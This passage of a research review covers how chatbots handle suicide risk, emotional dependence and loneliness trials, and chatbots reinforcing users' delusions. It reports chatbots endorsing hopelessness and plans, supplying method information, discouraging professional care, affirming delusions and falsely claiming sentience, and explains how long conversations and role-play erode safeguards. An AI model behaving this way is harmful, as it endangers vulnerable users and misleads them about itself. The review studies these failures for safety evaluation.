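| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 77–93% | 44–58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 88% |

Grok's results show that a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still handle it badly, but the flags vary widely in seriousness. About five in six of Grok's flags at the planning stage were for discouraging or replacing professional care, taking the place of other people, or playing down the problem. The judge flagged information about methods, which is more dangerous, about 0.9 times per planning conversation with the companion chatbots, 0.3 times with Grok, 0.1 times with Gemini and Claude, and never with GPT-5.5. The companion chatbots also gave a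 crisis referral in only 18% of planning conversations, compared with 97% for the general-purpose chatbots.

Liao and colleagues asked six experts to review the definitions of these behaviours but did not compare the judge's scores with clinicians' scores, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An OpenAI judge might also rate an OpenAI chatbot more favourably. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between Character.AI and Claude.

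### Why safeguards weaken

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on in both of Weilnhammer and colleagues' main breakdowns, by vulnerability and by aim. This was partly because the simulated users kept pushing. When the researchers replaced a user's message with a calmer one, the chatbot's next reply became much safer. The chatbot's own earlier replies also contributed. Replacing its first seriously concerning reply with a safer one made its later replies safer for at least five turns, though only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

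A model continues whatever is in its context, so a long run of gloomy agreement makes further agreement more likely, and safety training has to counteract this tendency. But length alone is not necessarily harmful. When Moore and colleagues inserted their test messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions, sometimes after a hundred turns or more, the models' replies improved slightly. A transcript full of a competent therapist's replies may lead a model to respond competently, although the inserted messages did not follow naturally from the conversation and may have stood out.

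In long conversations, the software may also drop or condense the oldest messages, including the one in which the user first mentioned wanting to die. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a danger that is only visible across many messages.

Role-play adds instructions that compete with safety training. When a model is told to stay in character as a jealous lover or a rival, little in its instructions prompts it to leave the role and mention a crisis line. Kind characters are not necessarily safer. At the planning stage, Liao and colleagues' judge recorded an average of 21.2 harmful flags per conversation for Character.AI's "Best Friend" and 19.7 for its "Bully Cheerleader." The bully shamed users more, while the friend more often endorsed their hopelessness and plans. In one conversation with the friend, a content filter intervened only at turn 18, and the character resumed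 its role in the next turn.

Hints are difficult for chatbots because no single message contains the warning. Not all chatbots become more careful when the danger is more explicit. When the simulated user described a plan instead of only expressing suicidal thoughts, the share of conversations with five or more harmful flags fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok.

### Companies' own figures

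In October 2025, OpenAI reported testing an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Based on automated scoring, the model complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI put the reliability of its latest models in long conversations at over 95%.

Models have improved in independent tests. In the largest, described in Axios' *Study* (2026), the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described their safety work to Axios when asked about the results, but gave no figures of their own.

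Test results differ on how much of the problem remains. Liao and colleagues' judge flagged at least one harmful behaviour in 48% of conversations with GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one OpenAI had scored at 91%. Part of the gap comes from different standards, and part from whether failures are counted per reply or per conversation. If a chatbot gives an acceptable reply 97% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through 20 replies without a failure is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so nearly half of its 20-reply conversations would contain one. Real failures tend to cluster, which would lower that share, but a company reporting on replies and a researcher reporting on conversations could still publish very different numbers about the same chatbot.

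### A hint inside a story

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job and no longer speaks to his sister. Two hours later he asks for help with a short story about an unemployed man, estranged from his sister, who spends his last evening putting his affairs in order. He wants the ending to feel peaceful. He may be writing fiction or describing his own plans.

McBain's test scores only whether a chatbot answers an isolated question, so it could not assess the reply. The messages in the 29-chatbot study state the risk more openly than this message does. VERA-MH is a closer match because its guide covers indirect signs of risk. It treats missing a sign as potentially harmful, but treats a false positive, such as questioning a novelist who is well, as a minor fault. Training a chatbot to score well on VERA-MH would therefore make it ask too often rather than too rarely.

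The chatbot should err toward asking, because a direct question takes a novelist only a few seconds to answer. It could point out that the character resembles the man, ask whether he is thinking of ending his own life, and hold off on the peaceful ending until he answers. If he says no, it could continue the story but still leave out methods and avoid presenting the death as a relief. People at risk often deny suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot should take these precautions whatever he answers. The writer would lose some freedom, but few stories need technical detail about a death.

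Transluce found most current models too willing to help with suicide-related fiction and farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The models increasingly gave this help while also urging the user to seek support. A scorer that checked only whether a reply mentioned a crisis line would pass such a reply. Liao and colleagues' method would fail it if the judge flagged the story as glorifying suicide, since one harmful flag outweighs any number of supportive remarks. But the method would also fail the same story written for a healthy novelist, because the judge has only the conversation to assess.

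### What simulated users cannot show

Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether scores on VERA-MH predict what happens to real users. The test uses simulated users, which cannot get better or worse and keep talking for as long as the test requires. A real person who finds a chatbot's questions tiresome may switch to a less careful chatbot, so a change that raises a chatbot's score could leave some users worse off. These tests also measure only whether the chatbot gave a crisis referral, not whether a referral helps the person who receives it.

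Simulated users also differ from the people they represent. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study found the simulated users' communication only somewhat realistic and noted that it was repetitive. The researchers told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 37% of the time. This weakens the test for people who reveal little, where it matters most. All ten profiles were adults, and no conversation ran past 20 turns, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months.

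Researchers could narrow this gap by using the same scoring guides to rate real conversations, with users' consent, and then following up with those users. Suppose people who received poorly rated replies later needed hospital treatment for self-harm more often than people who were equally distressed at the start but received better-rated replies. The scores would then be measuring something that matters to patients. If there were no such difference, rising scores would mean only that chatbots had become better at the test.

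## Emotional dependence and loneliness

Most people who talk to a chatbot for company never have a crisis. The concern is that they will gradually come to need the chatbot, see less of other people and end up lonelier than before. Researchers have tested this with randomised trials and year-long surveys. They found that people usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but those who talk to one the most tend to be lonelier.

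### Dependence, heavy use, attachment and addiction

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a felt need for it that persists despite harm and is hard to give up. Heavy use refers only to time spent and can occur without dependence. For example, a programmer may work with Claude for eight hours a day and switch to a competitor without missing it.

Attachment is an emotional bond, and it can be good for people. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes four signs of it: people stay close to the person or thing they are attached to, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their own lives. In one study that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Features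 such as constant availability can strengthen the bond, and users may grieve when an operator changes or withdraws a companion. Grief alone does not show dependence, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

Addiction is the closest of these to emotional dependence. It means compulsive behaviour that a person cannot control despite the damage it does. It need not involve affection, since someone may keep opening a role-play app out of boredom without caring about its characters. Researchers usually measure addiction separately, as "problematic use", and a person can be both addicted and emotionally dependent.

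### What the questionnaires measure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI that scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed participants felt when separated from ChatGPT and how much they felt they needed it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) proposes a questionnaire with statements such as "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and another saying that the AI plays an indispensable role in the user's emotional life.

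Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, measured something broader, which they call interaction intensity. Their seven questions cover daily minutes of use, whether chatbots are part of the user's routine, and whether the user would be sorry to lose them. A high score can therefore come from heavy use, fondness or dependence.

All these questions measure how much people use a chatbot or feel they need it, but not whether it has harmed them or whether they have tried and failed to stop. Fang and colleagues did measure harmful consequences, but on a separate scale for problematic use, so a researcher looking for dependence in the full sense would need people who score high on both scales.

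A man whose illness keeps him at home might talk to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening and look forward to it. He would be miserable without it, as he would be without his telephone. His brother phones on Sundays, a nurse visits twice a week, and he says he is content. He would score high for interaction intensity and probably for emotional dependence, but under the definition he is not dependent, because nothing suggests that the chatbot is harming him.

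That judgement would change if he stopped answering his brother's calls, or if he talked to the chatbot until four in the morning and couldn't stop when he decided to. A harm he cannot see is harder to rule out. Without the chatbot, he might have joined an online chess club and made friends there, and his contentment is no evidence against that. But anyone who calls him dependent for that reason needs some reason to think he would have joined.

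Someone can feel cared for by a chatbot and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 adults who used chatbots socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. The closer people felt to their chatbot, the more the relationship met their need to feel cared for and connected, but closeness was only weakly associated with how lonely they were.

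### Relief right after a conversation

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from a series of experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). One experiment varied the chatbot's instructions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that a useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it the most. After a single 15-minute conversation, the relief was about as great as after talking to another person.

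The chatbot also reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, apparently mainly because participants felt heard. In a further experiment, people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each conversation, but De Freitas acknowledges in the 2026 paper that the benefit did not build up from day to day.

Because participants were randomly assigned to their activities, loneliness beforehand cannot explain these differences. But participants knew which activity they had done, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. This is less of a problem when comparing the empathetic chatbot with the merely helpful one, since both groups had talked to a chatbot. The relief is probably real, but it was measured within minutes of a pleasant conversation, and loneliness usually lasts for months.

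### Trials of two to four weeks

A team at the University of British Columbia tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness over time. In the trial, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester students did one of three things each day for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

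Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students reported less negative mood afterward. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that giving support matters as much as receiving it.

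De Freitas objects that the students with human partners had briefly met them face to face, and that the chatbot, Sam, may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both differences could have favoured the human partners. But unless memory is essential to the effect, they don't explain why Sam, which was built to be an ideal friend, did no better than a one-sentence journal entry.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, in social health (a score for belonging and satisfaction with relationships) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

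Replika users did report a stronger desire to connect on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale against roughly 1.5 for the word-game players, but the gap had closed by day 21. The three questions asked whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score could be a good sign if Replika had made people more interested in company, but it could equally mean that they lacked company or support.

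Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive ones. However, the researchers did not assign participants to see it that way, and participants' social health scores did not show the same pattern. People who like a chatbot may simply be more inclined to say it helped them.

Both trials were too small to reliably detect modest effects, so a chatbot could have made participants a little more or less lonely without either trial showing it. With about 78 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). The Canadian trial had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

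A French trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group rated the conversations as pleasant. The AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

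This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, but the effect may be small. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. On their loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, that would be about a tenth of a point if scores had a standard deviation of two points. Few people would notice such a change in themselves, though it could still matter across a large population.

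The control group had no daily task either. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out. If so, the harm might come from dwelling on personal troubles every day, and keeping a diary might have caused the same harm. The Canadian trial compared a chatbot with a journal and found no difference, but it was too small to be conclusive.

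### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. A woman whose partner has just left may start talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night. She is then a lonely heavy user, but ChatGPT did not make her lonely. A third factor can also mislead. For instance, an illness that keeps someone at home may cause both the loneliness and the chatting.

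Random assignment solves this problem, but only for the factors researchers assign. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. The March 2025 version of their paper reported that voice had some advantages over text. The latest version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

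Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition. In the paper's March 2025 version, the association was stronger for emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.10) than for loneliness (0.03). Because participants decided how long to talk, reverse causation is possible despite the random assignment. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but a bad second week alone could have made someone talk more and finish lonelier.

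Participants averaged just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for hours. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial also cannot show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

One result from this trial does come from comparing randomly assigned groups. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports how participants' stated preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. Five minutes a day with an ordinary assistant may therefore change whom people say they would confide in, even if a month is too short for this to affect their loneliness.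 People may not act on the preferences they state.

### Following users for a year

To address reverse causation, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They tested whether loneliness at one survey predicted social use of chatbots at the next, and whether such use predicted later loneliness. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 answered all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

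People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, so reverse causation does occur. But people who increased their use also felt more isolated four months later. This second result depended on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

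Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves and changes slowly. The result for isolation may also have been a chance finding. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. They accounted for major events such as a breakup or a move, but people's lives can get worse in ways that surveys don't cover.

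Zhang and colleagues surveyed a more committed group, 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and that continued use was associated with lower well-being, even after adjustment for initial well-being. Disclosing personal matters and using chatbots for companionship showed the same pattern.

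These indirect associations were between −0.02 and −0.03. A coefficient of −0.03 means that users whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through their continued use. That is about 0.04 of a point on a seven-point scale, judging by the spread of answers to the six well-being questions. Earlier use had no significant direct association with later well-being.

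The study also tested for social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. At the follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with people in person (coefficient −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being (coefficient about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about −0.02 between chatbot use and well-being through displacement. Once the study accounted for time with people, the remaining association between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant.

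That fits displacement but doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it had fallen since the start. They also measured well-being and current chatbot use in the same survey. The figures would look the same if users had first become depressed, then stopped seeing friends and started talking to characters instead. When the researchers simulated usage at points between the two surveys, the association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier usage. Either reverse causation or a chatbot effect that fades quickly would produce that pattern.

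Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since 62.9% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second, but individuals did not necessarily become that much less satisfied, because the two groups differ. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for who returned, but it can account only for differences that their model captures.

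Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. People who had started using them mainly for companionship were no more likely to have continued than people who had started for other reasons. So many users can evidently give up a companion chatbot, though the survey did not establish how hard they found it.

### How relief and loneliness can go together

The table shows which of these results loneliness beforehand could explain.

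| Study | What the researchers compared | Duration | Main result | Could loneliness beforehand explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot and other activities | 15 minutes to a week | Less lonely straight after a chat | No |
| UBC Psychology | Chatbot, stranger and journal | 2 weeks | Less lonely only after texting a stranger | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | No difference in loneliness | No |
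| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations and usual habits | 4 weeks | Lonelier after AI conversations | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No difference between conditions; worse outcomes among heavier users | Yes, for heavier users |
| Folk and Dunn | The same people at four surveys | 12 months | Isolation and social use predicted each other | Partly |
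| Zhang and colleagues | The same people at two surveys | About 12 months | Slightly lower well-being with sustained use | Partly |

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly but still make someone lonelier over time. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes each evening. By bedtime she feels less lonely, as we would expect from the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Because she feels better, she puts off ringing an old friend and skips the local choir. After months of this, she could be lonelier than she would have been without the chatbot, even though each conversation helped at the time.

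In the French results, participants who talked to AI ate more dinners alone, which suggests that something like this happens to some people. A daily conversation rarely takes as long as dinner with a friend, so lost time probably doesn't fully explain the finding. People may also become less inclined to seek company, and the shift in preferences in the MIT and OpenAI trial also suggests this. Nobody has yet shown that such a shift leads to fewer friendships.

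But perhaps the woman would never have joined the choir. In that case the chatbot improves her evening and changes nothing else, and heavy use is associated with loneliness because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The two smaller trials are consistent with this explanation, since neither found that chatbots made people lonelier, but they are equally consistent with a small harm. The French trial could detect effects about one-seventh the size of those the smaller trials could detect, so its result does not contradict theirs.

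Chatbots may also help some people and harm others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Isolated users may be the most easily harmed, or the isolated people who ask for support may be those who were already struggling. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by recruiting isolated people who already talk to a chatbot every day and asking a random half of them to cut down for a few months.

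On present evidence, a chatbot is a poor treatment for loneliness in adults who have other people they could talk to. Regular personal conversations with one probably make these adults slightly lonelier on average. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause severe loneliness or widespread emotional dependence, partly because so few studies measure dependence together with harm. The French average may be a bad guide for someone like the housebound man, because he has little time with friends to lose. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and warned that these may also be the people whom chatbots isolate further.

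## Delusions that chatbots reinforce

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with great conviction, keeps despite clear evidence against it, and does not get from their culture or religion. Milder versions are common in the general population. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a delusion becomes clinically serious when the person is preoccupied with it, distressed by it and very sure of it. During long use of a chatbot, some people have come to believe that it is conscious, that they have made a great scientific discovery, or that their relatives are plotting against them.

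### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. The press began writing about "AI psychosis" in mid-2025, but it is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, object that the reported cases typically involve only delusions. The phrase also implies that AI caused the illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

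### Trigger, aggravation or theme

A chatbot might trigger a first episode of psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. One possible example is a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that her chat log showed the chatbot encouraging this belief and telling her she was not crazy. But she had also been short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, and both can contribute to psychosis.

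A chatbot might worsen an existing illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and he went on to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have slowed his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill. In UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

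A chatbot might supply only the theme of a delusion that would have developed anyway. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have woven new technology into their delusions for over a century. Someone who would once have feared the radio may now fear ChatGPT, and in that case taking ChatGPT away would change only what the delusion is about. But Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, points out in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots differ from earlier technology because they answer, and their answers can reinforce the belief.

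### The 185 accounts

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. About two-thirds of the accounts concerned ChatGPT. Pairs of clinical raters judged that 102 accounts (55%) described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of the 102 and persecutory beliefs in 35. The most common theme, in 47, was that the AI was conscious.

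The chatbot did not necessarily challenge the beliefs in the other 52 accounts. Many people who wrote about someone else may never have seen the chats, and nobody systematically asked them what the chatbot had said.

The form that relatives and friends filled in also affected the results. It included a question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real, which may partly explain why that theme ranked first. It had no question about earlier diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of accounts overall, but in 55% of those that users wrote themselves and only 9% of those that others wrote. The 32% is probably too low, so it does not show that most of these people had been well. The raters suspected a first-ever mental illness in 45% of accounts, but they often disagreed about which ones.

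Only 86 accounts gave a date when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's persistent memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues note the coincidence but add that growing use of chatbots might explain the cluster. The form's timing could also have contributed, because it opened in August 2025, when someone whose troubles had started that spring was more likely to find it than someone who had recovered a year before.

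Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as a preliminary signal. The accounts came from people who wanted to report harm, often months later, and nobody could verify the diagnoses. These accounts cannot show how common such delusions are or whether chatbots caused them.

### What patient records show

Researchers can calculate a rate from health records because they know how many patients' records they searched. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, the records covered September 2022 to June 2025, and 126 patients' notes mentioned chatbots. Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 whose delusions it had worsened.

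That is about one patient in 1,400 with any apparent harm and one in 4,900 with worsened delusions. The true figures could be much higher, because the search found only cases that staff had written down. Østergaard calls the recorded cases the tip of the iceberg. But staff may have blamed a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway, and the researchers do not claim to have shown causation. Some patients' chatbot use seemed helpful, for instance in understanding their symptoms. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so the study is better evidence about worsened illness than about first episodes in healthy people.

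Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) knew of no other published analysis of how often this happens when they began a similar search at a medical centre in Tennessee, reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure, like its estimate for suicidal intent, does not measure harm.

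### How the feedback loop is supposed to work

Suppose a man who has been sleeping badly notices the same number on several receipts and asks a chatbot whether it means anything. The chatbot replies that he has spotted something most people miss, and suggests that the number appears when he is on the right path. That reply stays in the context, so when he returns with another receipt, the model continues a conversation in which the number already has a meaning, and it offers to help him keep a log. His question has become a theory that the chatbot seems to confirm. He states the theory as fact in his next message, which gives the model more to agree with.

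Nicholls and colleagues add that a chatbot often sounds more certain than the user feels, and that family and doctors may come to seem less credible than the chatbot. They explain that the problem is recent because the first version of ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words of conversation, so it soon lost track of a developing theory. Some models can now take in hundreds of times as much, and persistent memory can carry the theory into new conversations.

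The loop works as described only if models affirm delusional messages, long delusional conversations make them do so more, and their replies strengthen the user's belief. Researchers have tested all three claims, and the results are most certain for the first and least certain for the third.

### Whether chatbots affirm delusions

In a test of single messages, Shen and colleagues sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and wording, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher when the message suggested psychosis. For GPT-5, they were nine times higher.

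Odds differ from probabilities. If, hypothetically, 5% of replies to ordinary messages were rated "less appropriate", odds 43 times higher would mean that about 69% of replies to psychotic messages were. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) reports a lower figure for the same study, which would reduce that share to about 58%. Under either figure, the free version often failed. However, the "less appropriate" replies included partly appropriate ones, and OpenAI had replaced the tested versions by the time the study appeared.

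*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages. The model then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5.1 judged it. The table shows how often the replies endorsed a delusion or misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had done so.

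| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% |

The first row is a misleading baseline because the researchers selected the original chatbots' worst stretches. GPT-4o did far better when they retested it, though this may also be partly because the retest left out the persistent memory and hidden instructions that the original products used. The retested GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still much safer than it. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it might have been biased towards GPT-5.4 but not towards Claude.

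### What a long conversation does to the model

Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality. In December 2025 the researchers gave five models test messages after all of this conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored its risky and protective features from 0 to 3.

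GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with the full history. With no history, it told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but with the full history it described itself as an emergent mind. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest overall and scored 1.65 even without history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. They often acknowledged that earlier replies had been wrong, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal.

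*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises this study for testing only five models and for adapting the script during the conversation. The second objection matters less, because all five models received the same finished transcript. A more serious weakness is that the study had only one invented user and usually one reply per test message.

DelusionEval is less reassuring about newer models. GPT-5.4 did worse when Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the real conversations. With an extra 350 messages, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal ideation rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Lee's claims may have become so extreme that a careful model could easily recognise them as delusions, whereas real users may drift more gradually. Training has made some models more resistant, but these results do not show that they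 stay safe over months of use.

### Whether the chatbot changes the user

Mehta and colleagues studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them members of the Human Line Project, and used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They compared two statistical models of how the conversations developed. In the first, only a user's own earlier messages affected how likely they were to write something delusional. The second also allowed the chatbot's messages to have an effect, and it fitted the logs much better.

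A delusional message from the user made a delusional reply far more likely, but only briefly. The chatbot's delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on the user, but the effect lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest effect, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional. If that is right, a chatbot would need to be able to abandon what it had already written, as well as be less agreeable to the user.

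These results do not rule out that the delusions would have developed anyway. A man entering a manic episode might write more delusional messages every day regardless of the chatbot's replies. Those replies could still help predict his next message because they reflect how ill he has become. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors like this could mislead them, and that their labels describe what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it. The software also used the three previous messages to label each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

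An experiment on people would give clearer evidence, but researchers cannot ethically try to make anyone delusional. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated conversations and found that delusional language grew much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to signs of delusion, though a simulated user has no beliefs to change.

### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found 83-year-old Suzanne Eberson Adams and her 56-year-old son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, dead in the home they shared. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had come to believe that his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him.

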